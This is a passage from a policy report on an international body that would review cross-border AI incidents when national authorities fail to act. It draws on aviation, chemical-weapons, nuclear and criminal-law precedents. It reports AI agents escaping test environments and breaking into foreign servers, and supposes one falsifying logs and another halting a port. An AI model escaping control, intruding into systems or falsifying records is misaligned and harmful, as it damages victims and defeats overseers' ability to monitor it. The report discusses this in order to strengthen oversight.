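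The treaty would also have to treat a refusal like silence and require the home state to make the developer hand over its records. Without that duty, the reviewer would have to work from what others chose to disclose, as the UN panel did.

Annex 13 also has no role for an international investigator. Under paragraph 5.1.3, the fallback investigator is always another state. ICAO mostly receives reports, although its council has ordered fact-finding in exceptional cases, such as Belarus's diversion of a Ryanair flight in 2021.

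### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives international inspectors the right of entry that Annex 13 lacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared sites. Any member state that suspects a breach can also request a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member state.

The accused state has no right to refuse an inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but it must do so within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The state must then begin recording vehicles that leave the site, and must let the inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. An AI body would also want the evidence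 preserved before any argument over access.

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim to have proved its innocence. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples from the scene but did not request an inspection in Russia.

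The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though that effect is hard to measure. But a power that depends on one government accusing another could easily go unused in AI as well, especially if the accused were the United States or China. The 30-day rule suggests a better approach, in which a missed deadline would start the review automatically and no government would have to decide when to accuse another.

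The Convention protects secrets through *managed access*, in which the inspected state negotiates with the inspectors over what they may see. The state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present, or ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random to inspect. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected breach. A company that invoked trade secrets under a similar rule would have to offer the reviewer another way to answer the question.

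The OPCW has also had to investigate without access. A joint UN-OPCW team used to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. The following year, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation do this itself, and it set up the Investigation and Identification Team. Bashar al-Assad's government refused to work with the team, which relied on witnesses, samples, munition fragments and satellite images. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several attacks, including the one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

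The Syrian investigations suggest that reviewers can gather evidence even when a government shuts them out, but AI incidents leave less evidence outside the responsible party's control. In Syria, survivors and soil samples could show that an attack had happened and help identify who did it. The Medicare server held traces of the intrusion, but Australia might never have linked them to OpenAI without the company's email.

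### Nuclear inspections and draft AI treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies much less on suspicion. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the amounts, seal containers and install cameras. If something goes missing, the agency already has a record of what should be there. In 1992, its samples from North Korea did not match the country's declared plutonium production. North Korea refused a special inspection of two further sites, but the agency could use the mismatch to show why it had asked for one. In 1993, the agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council.

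An AI body could keep a similar baseline without reading any company's logs. Developers could regularly send it a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the logs and cannot be used to reconstruct them. If an incident later came to light, the reviewer could check the logs the company handed over against the fingerprint to see whether they had been changed. The fingerprint would not prove that the original logs were complete or accurate, so a record that an agent had falsified before the fingerprint was taken would pass the check.

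The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so they accept IAEA safeguards only at civilian sites they volunteer. They might well demand a similar exception for military AI.

Some draft AI treaties already include inspections, but mostly to find forbidden activity. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement to prevent the early creation of superintelligence. It provides for challenge inspections, mainly to detect hidden AI chips and banned training, so inspectors would count chips and check what the chips were running. A fallback reviewer would instead need transcripts and staff interviews from a company whose training was legal. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty in the field, requires its members to report on how they implement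 it but gives no one the power to inspect.

### Protecting secrets inside an AI company

Managed access could work fairly well for most AI evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the full report on the Hugging Face breach, describes an informal version. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

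Three kinds of secret would need different treatment:

- **Trade secrets.** Reviewers could read training methods and test results on the company's own machines, without taking copies away.
- **Personal data.** The 2026 break-ins mostly involved test runs, which contain few users' conversations. In a case like the Grok images, software could remove names before reviewers saw the records, with victims' consent for anything more.
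- **Security-sensitive details.** Reviewers could run a model without receiving its weights. They could also hold back a description of how an agent broke in until the victims had repaired their systems.

Random selection would suit transcripts even better than buildings. A small team could not read all of a company's 481 million transcripts, but it could choose a few thousand at random and compare them with those the company selected. If the company's selection looked much milder than the random sample, the reviewers would know to ask for more.

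Trade secrets are the hardest of the three to handle, because a secret method may have caused the incident. A chemical company can cover its control panels, and a sample test will still detect nerve agent. But the UN panel's main worry about the Hugging Face agents was that current training methods can produce behaviour like theirs. If a particular method had caused a breach, a rule protecting training methods would also hide the cause. The reviewer would have to see the full method, then decide how much of it other developers needed to know to avoid the same failure.

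Outsiders who see the evidence may still be unable to interpret it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues that people are discussing audits before there is much to audit. Companies seldom make standardised claims about risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Chemical inspectors, by contrast, have agreed tests and a network of approved laboratories.

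This problem is smaller for a fallback reviewer than for someone estimating the risk of future models. Whether a test environment had an open internet connection and whether anyone responded to an alert are ordinary technical questions. It is harder to determine why the agent chose to use the connection, and two teams might reach different answers from the same transcripts. The OPCW sends samples to more than one laboratory, and an AI body could likewise give the hardest questions to separate teams and publish any disagreement.

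### What voluntary access has produced

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months and gives METR a fuller version of some reports. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would interfere with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to break-ins by its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

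METR's reviewers read the internal version of that report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

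Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of the report, and these led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring and could not have checked those examples. Monitoring would be one of a fallback reviewer's main subjects, since it determines how soon a company learns that an agent has escaped.

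Anthropic could also redact any part of this review or veto its publication, but it did neither. In response to Anthropic's comments, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes, clarified some points and improved part of their methodology, but did not change their conclusions. They worked solely from the internal report, so they could assess only Anthropic's summary of its evidence.

An earlier METR review shows why the raw data is useful. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, largely because of evidence from elsewhere, but found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR probably would not have found the mistake from the summary alone.

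Anthropic later gave METR much more access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied internal measurements and spoke to researchers to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

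This time, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help competitors speed up their own work. That reason is plausible, and withholding the material may even serve the public interest, but it leaves readers to trust METR's judgment.

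Dario Amodei of Anthropic has promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR, one such evaluator, is too small and too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last objection is the strongest. METR's social ties have not stopped it from publishing findings unfavorable to Anthropic. But Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests or end its access altogether, whereas a bank cannot make its supervisor leave.

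Voluntary access also works best when the company wants a good relationship with its reviewers, which is least likely after an incident that could lead to a lawsuit. An international body would need a legal right to see the evidence, including evidence it could not publish. Someone other than the developer should make the final decision on redactions. At a minimum, the body should follow METR's practice of telling readers which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot see.

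### Learning without blame

Under Annex 13, an investigation must aim solely to prevent accidents and must be separate from any proceedings to establish blame or liability. Investigators may not publicly disclose the names of people involved in an accident. The state must keep witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and investigators' own analysis for safety purposes only, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely harm to this and future investigations. ICAO explains that people may otherwise stop speaking openly to investigators.

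The same reasoning applies to AI engineers. A reviewer needs to hear from the person who misconfigured a test or ignored an alert, and that person will say little if the transcript might go to a prosecutor.

But courts can still get the underlying facts under these rules. States must direct requests for records to the original source where they can, so a prosecutor would ask the airline for the airline's documents. An AI body could likewise protect what an engineer told its investigators, while a court could still order the developer to produce its logs.

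No-blame investigation also works in aviation because other institutions deal with blame. Regulators can ground an airline, and passengers' families can claim compensation under international treaties. For a cross-border AI incident, there may be no such institutions, so a report that avoided fault could be the only official response. It could then be criticized, as the UN panel was, for treating corporate decisions as a technical problem.

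Fallback review also questions a government's conduct from the start, because the reviewer opens a case when national authorities have not done their job. This is true even if the reviewer blames nobody at the company. A trigger based on silence or a missed deadline makes the review less of an accusation, but a home state would still notice the implied criticism.

The OPCW's experience suggests that one organisation can both establish what happened and assign responsibility, though with some loss of cooperation and unity. Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria established whether chemical weapons had been used, but was not allowed to determine who had used them. Assad's government let that mission visit Douma, after delays, but refused to deal with the separate team that assigned responsibility. This is weak evidence that assigning blame reduces cooperation, because Syria had strong reasons to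 resist that team in particular. The vote to create the team also divided the OPCW's members.

For AI, the best arrangement would probably be two units under one treaty. A technical unit would interview staff in confidence and publish the incident's causes without naming individuals. A review panel would decide whether governments had acted adequately, using the technical unit's published findings, official records and the governments' own evidence, but not the confidential interviews. Two separate organisations would offer stronger protection, but would cost more and might each struggle to get access to the same logs.

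The two aims would still conflict in some cases. An air accident investigator who suspects sabotage must inform the security authorities at once. An AI investigator who learned that executives had knowingly hidden a breach could hardly keep that confidential either. The treaty would need to define this exception to confidentiality narrowly and require investigators to explain it to witnesses before interviewing them, which would lead some witnesses to say less.

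## Private companies and people acting for states

Even with all the evidence it wanted, a review panel might still have to work out whose conduct it was judging. When a company's AI agent breaks into a foreign server, international law usually reaches the company only through the government that should have supervised it. The break-in may be the government's own act if a government laboratory runs the agent, and foreign courts may then have no power over the officials involved. Government contractors fall between these two cases.

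### Reaching a company through its home state

Treaties bind the states that join them, so an international body normally deals with a company by asking whether its home state took reasonable steps to stop the company from harming other countries. In the classic example, an arbitral tribunal in 1941 held Canada responsible for sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia, which had damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington.

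This duty requires effort more than results, and it depends on what the government knew. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. The judges never established who laid the mines, but they concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships.

On that reasoning, Australia would have a weak claim against the United States over the Medicare breach. Nothing suggests that American officials knew about the agent in June, when OpenAI had not noticed it. The claim would be stronger if a second agent got out the same way after officials had read a report on the first. Those officials might not need to be federal, because the acts of regional authorities count as the state's own. A report to California's Office of Emergency Services could arguably count as notice to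 the United States. Incident-reporting laws may therefore increase a home state's responsibility to foreigners, which gives a cautious government a reason not to want the reports.

Most designs for AI institutions accept this indirect route. Bajgar and Horenovsky, for example, would leave enforcement against companies mainly to national or EU courts. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries. The organisation would leave companies to their national regulators, partly to keep developers' secrets within the country. The threat of lost sales would put pressure on companies without the organisation ever having to question them.

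### Bodies that deal with companies directly

The main exception is the European Commission, which can fine AI developers. In December 2025 it used a similar power to fine X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly over misleading account verification. However, the Commission collects its fines through the courts of member states, so it has little power over a company without assets or customers in Europe.

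Deep-sea mining offers a model that depends on the company's consent. A firm that wants to explore the seabed beyond national waters needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which can fine it or suspend its rights for serious breaches. The firm can also appear as a party before an international chamber of judges. An AI treaty could require developers to sign a similar contract before selling in member states. But the United States has not joined the seabed treaty, and in 2025 a mining company applied for an American permit instead of an international one. A developer could try the same thing if its home state did not join the AI treaty.

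International criminal courts have mostly not tried companies. Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits the ICC's jurisdiction to "natural persons", meaning human beings. Some of the states that negotiated the statute wanted to include companies, partly because a company is more likely to be able to compensate victims. One objection concerned complementarity. Many countries could not prosecute companies under their own law, so the ICC might have found them unable to act and taken over their cases.

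The African Union adopted a broader rule in 2014. Article 46C of its Malabo Protocol would let a new criminal chamber of the African court try companies. Traditionally, only people stand trial for international crimes, according to the ILA Reporter, a legal blog. The article suits large organisations unusually well because prosecutors could prove that a company knew something even if no single employee had all the relevant information. At an AI developer, one team might know that an agent had an open internet connection while another had seen it probing outside servers. Under Article 46C, both facts would count as the company's knowledge.

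The protocol is not yet in force because it needs 15 ratifications, and only Angola had ratified it by June 2026, according to *The “Impunity Clause” by Another Name* (Ayuko, 2026). Its list of crimes also omits computer intrusion, so the court could hear a case involving an AI agent only if the agent had contributed to a listed crime, such as terrorism or a war crime.

### The television company in The Hague

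One international tribunal has put companies on trial. The UN and Lebanon set up the Special Tribunal for Lebanon to try the killers of Rafic Hariri, a former prime minister who died in a bombing in 2005. In August 2012, the Lebanese channel Al Jadeed broadcast five programmes about people it described as the tribunal's confidential witnesses. The tribunal charged the company and Karma Al Khayat, its deputy head of news, with contempt.

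The first judge dismissed the charges against the company because he thought the tribunal could try only people. The appeal judges reinstated them in October 2014. A note by the American Society of International Law quotes their reasoning that "person" can include "both natural human beings and legal entities". The judges also relied on the tribunal's need to protect its own proceedings. *The prosecution of corporations before a hybrid international criminal tribunal*, a case note on the rulings, credits this decision and a parallel one with opening the way to the first trials of companies in international criminal law.

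After deciding that they could try a company, the judges of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon had to decide when a person's conduct counts as the company's. In the *Public Redacted Version of Judgment on Appeal* (2016), they found no treaty, custom or general principle clear enough to answer this, so they used Lebanese law. The prosecutor had to identify a specific person who had committed the offence and show that this person had authority to act for the company and had acted on its behalf or with its resources.

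The tribunal cleared Al Jadeed of both charges, and its appeal judges overturned Al Khayat's conviction for leaving the programmes online after a court order. The trial judge had inferred that she received the order because a tribunal official emailed it to an address she used and got no failed-delivery notice. The appeal judges said the email might have landed in her junk folder. In the parallel case, the tribunal convicted a newspaper company and fined it €6,000.

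The case is a narrow precedent for AI, since a court's power to punish contempt exists to protect the court. It is more useful as a warning about proof. A reviewer that had to show beyond reasonable doubt that a particular manager had read a particular alert would often fail, even if the company had plainly ignored it. If the reviewer applied the law of the company's own country, it would also judge the same incident differently for a company in California than for one in Beijing. An AI treaty would need its own rule on corporate knowledge, and Article 46C is a reasonable draft.

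### Complaints to National Contact Points

People can already complain about a multinational without going to court. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines on responsible business. Each of the 52 governments that have adopted them must have a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies operating in or from its territory. Anyone in any country can complain. Australia and the United States both have contact points, so an Australian hospital group could complain about OpenAI to either.

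The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) gives these results for 2025:

| Stage | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| New complaints | 120, more than double the previous record of 58 |
| Closed cases | 56, of which contact points had accepted 30 |
| Mediation | In 40% of accepted cases; a quarter of the mediated cases ended in agreement |
| Agreements of any kind | 7 |
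| Findings on whether the company had followed the guidelines | 7, all against the company |
| Average length of a concluded case | About 29 months, against a target of 12 to 14 |

At that pace, a complaint about the Medicare breach filed in October 2026 would conclude in March 2029.

The system is weaker than the seven findings suggest. Contact points usually make a finding only when a company refuses to take part or talks break down, and only seven of the 52 have made any in cases closed over the past three years. They also do little to check whether companies carry out their recommendations. In 2025, they followed up in six cases. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two cases and none in another two, and the contact points drew no conclusion in the other two.

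Still, the offices can handle complaints about software. In May 2025, the Dutch contact point found that Uber fell short of the guidelines in how it blocked drivers' accounts, given the risks of automated decisions. The case took four years, and there was no mediation because the two sides could not agree on terms. The French contact point made findings against Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean retailer, although neither China nor Singapore has adopted the guidelines. A Chinese AI developer with customers in France could face the same procedure. The OECD also adopted guidance on responsible AI in 2026, which gives future complainants something more specific to cite.

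OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) credits many complaints with changing how companies behave, but argues that contact points perform unequally and that only binding regulation will bring justice. These views are unsurprising from a campaigning network, but the OECD's own figures support the point about unequal performance, since five contact points received more than half of the new complaints.

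When a company has its headquarters in one member country and the alleged harm occurred in another, the office in the headquarters country usually leads, as it did in two-thirds of such cases closed in 2025. This makes sense if the aim is to change company policy, but it returns the complaint to the company's home state.

The system also includes a limited form of fallback review. A member government, OECD Watch or the official business and trade union advisers can ask the OECD's investment committee whether a contact point handled a case properly. The committee can clarify the guidelines and recommend improvements, but it cannot reopen the findings about the company. Governments accepted outside scrutiny of their contact points on those terms, and probably would not have accepted much more.

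### When conduct counts as a state's own

Attribution is the set of rules that decides when a person's or company's conduct counts as a state's. The standard text is in the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001). Like its articles on diplomatic protection, those on state responsibility guide courts without being a treaty. Four of them matter most for AI:

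- Article 4 covers state organs, from ministries and armies to local authorities.
- Article 5 covers people and bodies outside the government that the law empowers to use governmental authority, such as a private firm guarding prisoners.
- Article 8 covers anyone acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

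None of these articles treats software as an actor. A court would ask who ran the agent and on whose behalf. The agent's own choice of target would matter less, at least when a state organ launched it. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs' conduct even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so a government laboratory could not escape responsibility by saying that its staff had broken the rules.

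A private company's conduct is harder to attribute to a state. A government is not responsible for everything a company does just because it owns the company, regulates it or buys most of its products. Kubo Mačák, an international lawyer who applied Article 8 to cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate tests, so an affected state would need to meet only one. It could rely on a written order, for example, without proving that the government supervised the work.

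Courts disagree about how much control makes a state responsible for a private group's acts. In 1986, the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government. It did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because the United States had not had *effective control* of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999, the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Under that test, a state could be responsible for the acts of an organised armed group if it had *overall control*, which meant supporting the group and helping to plan its military activity. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007 and kept its own.

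A government that only funded a developer and discussed its plans would fall well short of effective control. It would have to direct the particular run that caused the harm. AI agents might leave better evidence of such direction than rebels do, because somebody writes down the agent's task and the developer's systems may record who approved it.

Article 11 can make a state responsible after the event. In 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, although it held that Iran had failed to protect the embassy. The militants' conduct became the state's once Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. If a company's AI agent accidentally broke into a foreign network, its government might not become responsible for the break-in by praising it, but probably would by ordering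 the company to keep the agent running there.

### Immunity

Attribution makes the state responsible, but its officials may still be immune from prosecution abroad. In April 2000, a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then Congo's foreign minister, over speeches that allegedly incited racial violence. The International Court of Justice held in 2002 that Belgium had to cancel the warrant because a serving foreign minister is immune from criminal proceedings in other countries, even for war crimes.

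Ayuko separates this *personal immunity* from the *functional immunity* of other officials. Personal immunity belongs to a few people at the top, covers private as well as official acts, and ends when they leave office. Functional immunity covers only official acts but continues after the official leaves. Most legal authorities think it does not protect people who commit international crimes. An AI incident would rarely be an international crime, so an engineer at a state laboratory would have a better claim to functional immunity than an official accused of torture.

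International courts can have different rules. Under Article 27 of the Rome Statute, heads of state and other officials have no exemption from criminal responsibility, and immunities do not stop the ICC from hearing a case. In a 2019 ruling on Jordan's failure to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, the ICC's appeals judges went further and held that customary law has never given heads of state immunity before an international court. Some scholars think the judges relied on too little state practice.

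By contrast, the Malabo Protocol would bar the African court from prosecuting serving heads of state and senior officials. If it came into force, the court could try a company for its part in a war crime, but could not try the minister who hired the company until that minister left office.

Abolishing immunity would matter little for most AI incidents. The ICC tries only the gravest international crimes and normally requires proof of intent and knowledge. It can try AI executives as well as generals, but none of the 2026 break-ins comes close to those crimes. A fallback body that reported on conduct without trying anyone could largely avoid the question of immunity, although officials might still refuse to be interviewed.

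### The diverted Ryanair flight

Aviation provides an example of an international body investigating a state. On 23 May 2021, a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius was crossing Belarus when a controller in Minsk told the pilots there was a bomb on board. They landed in Minsk, where nobody found a bomb and police arrested a passenger, the opposition journalist Raman Pratasevich.

Belarus opened a criminal investigation the same day. Without waiting for the result, ICAO's governing council ordered its own inquiry four days after the landing, after several governments asked for one. It used its power under the Chicago Convention to investigate obstacles to air navigation. ICAO's *Event Involving Ryanair Flight FR4978 in Belarus Airspace on 23 May 2021* (2022) describes how a team of ICAO staff gathered material from 12 countries and visited Belarus, Lithuania and Poland.

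Belarusian officials said the threat had reached Minsk airport by email at 9.25 Greenwich time. Records that Lithuania obtained from Switzerland, where the email provider is based, showed a single message to Minsk, sent at 9.56, about 26 minutes after the controller had warned the pilots. The team asked for the server logs, but Belarus replied that it had erased them under its data retention policy. It gave a similar explanation for missing airport video, although short extracts had appeared in a documentary that the authorities shared with the team.

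Belarus also said it could not find the controller, who had not returned from his summer leave. When ICAO first discussed the report in January 2022, council members expressed concern about the gaps in Belarus's information. American authorities then helped the team interview the controller by video in June. He contradicted the official account and described an unidentified person in the control centre who had been involved in passing on the threat.

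In July, the council condemned Belarus, concluding that senior Belarusian officials had ordered the controller to pass on a false threat (ICAO, 2022). Russia objected. The council's wording was stronger than that of the investigators, whose conclusions did not identify the person in the control centre. The council is made up of governments, and a home state accused over an AI incident would point out any similar gap between what investigators had found and what other governments had announced.

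The inquiry took almost 14 months and led to little direct punishment. The council sent the findings to ICAO's members, its assembly and the UN secretary-general. American prosecutors separately charged four Belarusian officials with conspiracy to commit aircraft piracy, but nobody had arrested them when the team finished its report.

Even so, the team disproved much of a government's story without that government's full cooperation. It could do so because copies of the evidence existed in Switzerland and Lithuania, and a witness had left the country. An AI agent running inside a state laboratory might leave no copies of the evidence elsewhere. The reviewer would then depend even more on former employees, who would need somewhere safe to go.

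### How far the criminal court's reasoning carries over

States created the ICC partly because governments protect their own soldiers and officials. A minister who ordered a massacre may also control the police, and an honest prosecutor may soon lose the job. Similarly, Belarus was unlikely to incriminate itself when it investigated the Ryanair flight. The same reasoning applies well to an AI system that a government runs itself.

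The argument for international review applies less well to private companies. Officials who investigate a private developer are not usually investigating themselves, and other people have reasons to press them to act. Customers can sue, competitors can complain, and a regional authority can act when the national government does not, as California's attorney general did over Grok. These pressures hardly exist when the suspect is an intelligence agency.

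But a government can have reasons to protect a company it doesn't own. A regulator that ignored an earlier warning has a reason to hide its own mistake. A government may also favour a company as a national champion, or see a foreign inquiry as an attack on its industry, as the US Justice Department did when it refused to help French prosecutors investigate X. Dependence may be the strongest motive. If the armed forces use a developer's models every day, officials may be reluctant to expose a flaw or suspend the service, even if the regulator is formally independent.

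A fallback body should therefore ask what the government stood to lose, instead of relying on the company's legal status. If the developer had no special connection with the state, the body could trust the national process at first. If the state had commissioned the work or relied heavily on the product, the body could demand proof at the start that the national process was independent, and set shorter deadlines. If a state organ ran the agent, the body could open its own inquiry within days, as ICAO did.

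The consequences and safeguards would differ too:

| | Person before the ICC | State before the International Court of Justice | Company before the European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | Prison, sometimes with a fine | Orders to stop and to repair the damage | Fines and orders to change its conduct |
| Proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Varies; "fully conclusive" for the gravest charges | The Commission must prove the breach, and the company gets the benefit of the doubt |
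| Defence | Silence, a lawyer and a public trial | An equal hearing, in a court whose jurisdiction it has accepted | Access to the file and a chance to reply, but a duty to supply documents and facts |

Companies have a weaker right to silence than people. The Commission can make a firm answer factual questions, though it cannot force the firm to admit a breach. American law likewise gives companies no constitutional right to withhold documents that might incriminate them. This would greatly help a body reviewing AI incidents, because the logs belong to the company. But the engineers who wrote the messages in those logs could face criminal charges themselves, and they have the stronger right to silence that individuals have.

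The criminal standard of proof would be too strict for a body that only judged whether an inquiry was adequate, because a finding that a regulator failed to interview witnesses, for example, would not send anyone to prison. The "reasonable grounds" standard that chemical weapons investigators used in Syria would be enough for most purposes. Before saying that an official had deliberately ordered an attack, the body should have stronger evidence and give that official a chance to answer.

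### Exclusions for defence and national security

Existing AI law leaves out much of the state conduct that most needs an outside reviewer. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company operates them. Because the use must be exclusive, a developer cannot remove a general-purpose model from the Act by selling it to one army.

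The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence entirely. A member may choose not to apply the convention to its national security activities, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. The convention otherwise covers public authorities and the companies that act on their behalf. Each member must also address the risks from other companies, but can choose how.

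Academic proposals make similar exceptions. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave military systems for later work. Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI, but define it in two ways. Their formal definition excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as intelligence. Elsewhere, they say whether AI is civilian depends on how people use it. A commercial model that an army later adopts would be civilian under the formal definition but military under the other. Since companies build the leading models and governments buy them, a fallback treaty would have to choose between these definitions.

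Despite these exclusions, the general rules on state responsibility still apply to an army's AI agent, as they do to its aircraft. But the affected state has no body to turn to whose job is to apply them. A fallback treaty could keep the exclusion for military operations while covering accidents in research and testing that damage civilian systems abroad. Governments would resist even that, because an inquiry into how a military agent escaped might reveal the agent's purpose.

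### One break-in, three operators

Suppose an agent built in country A breaks into the control system of a container port in country B and stops the cranes for three days. Nobody is hurt, but the port and its customers lose US$40 million.

In the simplest version, a company in A was testing the agent's hacking skills for its own purposes, and the agent escaped. The break-in does not legally count as A's act. The port can sue the company, which has no immunity, but it may have to sue in A's courts and will need the logs to prove its case. B has a claim against A only if A failed to take reasonable precautions, for example by ignoring a report of a similar escape that spring. A fallback body would give A's regulator time to investigate, and would ask whether the regulator was examining the company's controls as well as the damage.

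Suppose A's defence ministry had hired the company to look for weaknesses in shipping software. If the ministry told the company to break into foreign ports' systems, the break-in is A's act under Article 8. If it asked for tests on a copy of the software in a closed laboratory, A would generally not be responsible for an escape, because a state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not take on the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. A would be responsible, though, if ministry staff had effective control of the run, for example by choosing targets and restarting the agent when it failed.

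The contractor might claim to share its customer's immunity. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, argued that it had acted for foreign governments when WhatsApp sued it in California for hacking users' phones. An American appeals court rejected that argument in 2021. The port's lawsuit might therefore survive in an American court, though A could still withhold the contract as a military secret. A fallback body would need to see that contract, at least in confidence, before deciding how much to trust A's investigation.

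In the last version, a state laboratory ran the agent. The laboratory is an organ of A, so B does not have to prove that ministers knew about the test or that anyone intended the agent to leave. B still has to show that A broke an international obligation. Governments disagree about when a cyber intrusion breaks one, and Britain doubts that violating another state's sovereignty online is unlawful in itself. B would have a better case over cranes stopped for three days than over a few files read on a statistics server.

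The port would be worse off than if a company had run the agent, because state immunity would probably block the port's lawsuit in many courts. B would have to take up the port's claim, and could bring A before the International Court of Justice only if A had accepted the court's jurisdiction. A's investigators would be examining their own employer. An international inquiry would be most useful in this case, but A would also be least likely to allow one.

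Real laboratories do not always fit these categories. For example, universities and companies run most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories under contract, on government property. B would also see much the same traces on the port's computers in all three versions, and might not know for months who had commissioned the run. If a fallback body had to establish who commissioned it before opening a case, A could delay the review by keeping the contract secret. The body should be able to start with the break-in and require A to say who ordered the work.

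## What a finding could lead to and why states might accept or refuse

Suppose the body learns who ordered the port test and concludes that country A never investigated it properly. It must then act on that conclusion, and its options are listed below from mildest to most forceful.

| Result | Who has to act | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the case with a deadline | A's own authorities | After deferring to a state, the ICC's prosecutor can ask it for regular progress reports |
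| Published report | Nobody | ICAO's report on the diverted Ryanair flight |
| Safety recommendations | A must reply | Under Annex 13, a state has 90 days to answer a recommendation from another state |
| Warning to other states | Other governments, if they choose | WHO can share information about an outbreak without the government's agreement |
| Loss of certification | A must regain its certificate | American ratings of foreign aviation regulators |
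| Trade or market restrictions | Other governments | Financial countermeasures against Iran |
| Compensation | A or the developer must pay | The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million for debris from a satellite |

A duty to reply can put pressure on a government even if it doesn't have to comply. Under the aviation rule, a government can reject a recommendation but has to explain why. If the body recommended that A's regulator make developers cut the internet connection during hacking tests, A would have to do it or defend its refusal in writing. That refusal would be very awkward for A if another agent later escaped by the same route.

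Compensation is the hardest result to secure, because somebody has to set the amount. Under the 1972 convention on space objects, a claims commission can set it, but its award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound. Canada claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union after a Soviet satellite crashed on its territory in 1978, and settled for half in 1981.

Trade restrictions and loss of certification work only if other governments act on the finding. Financial regulation provides the best evidence on whether they would.

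### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members, including the United States and China, agree on standards and check how well each country meets them. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, set out the steps:

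1. At least six months before a visit, FATF's secretariat agrees a timetable with the country, which must show that its system meets the standards and works in practice.
2. The secretariat appoints about five experts from other governments, including specialists in law, finance and policing.
3. The experts spend about ten working days in the country.
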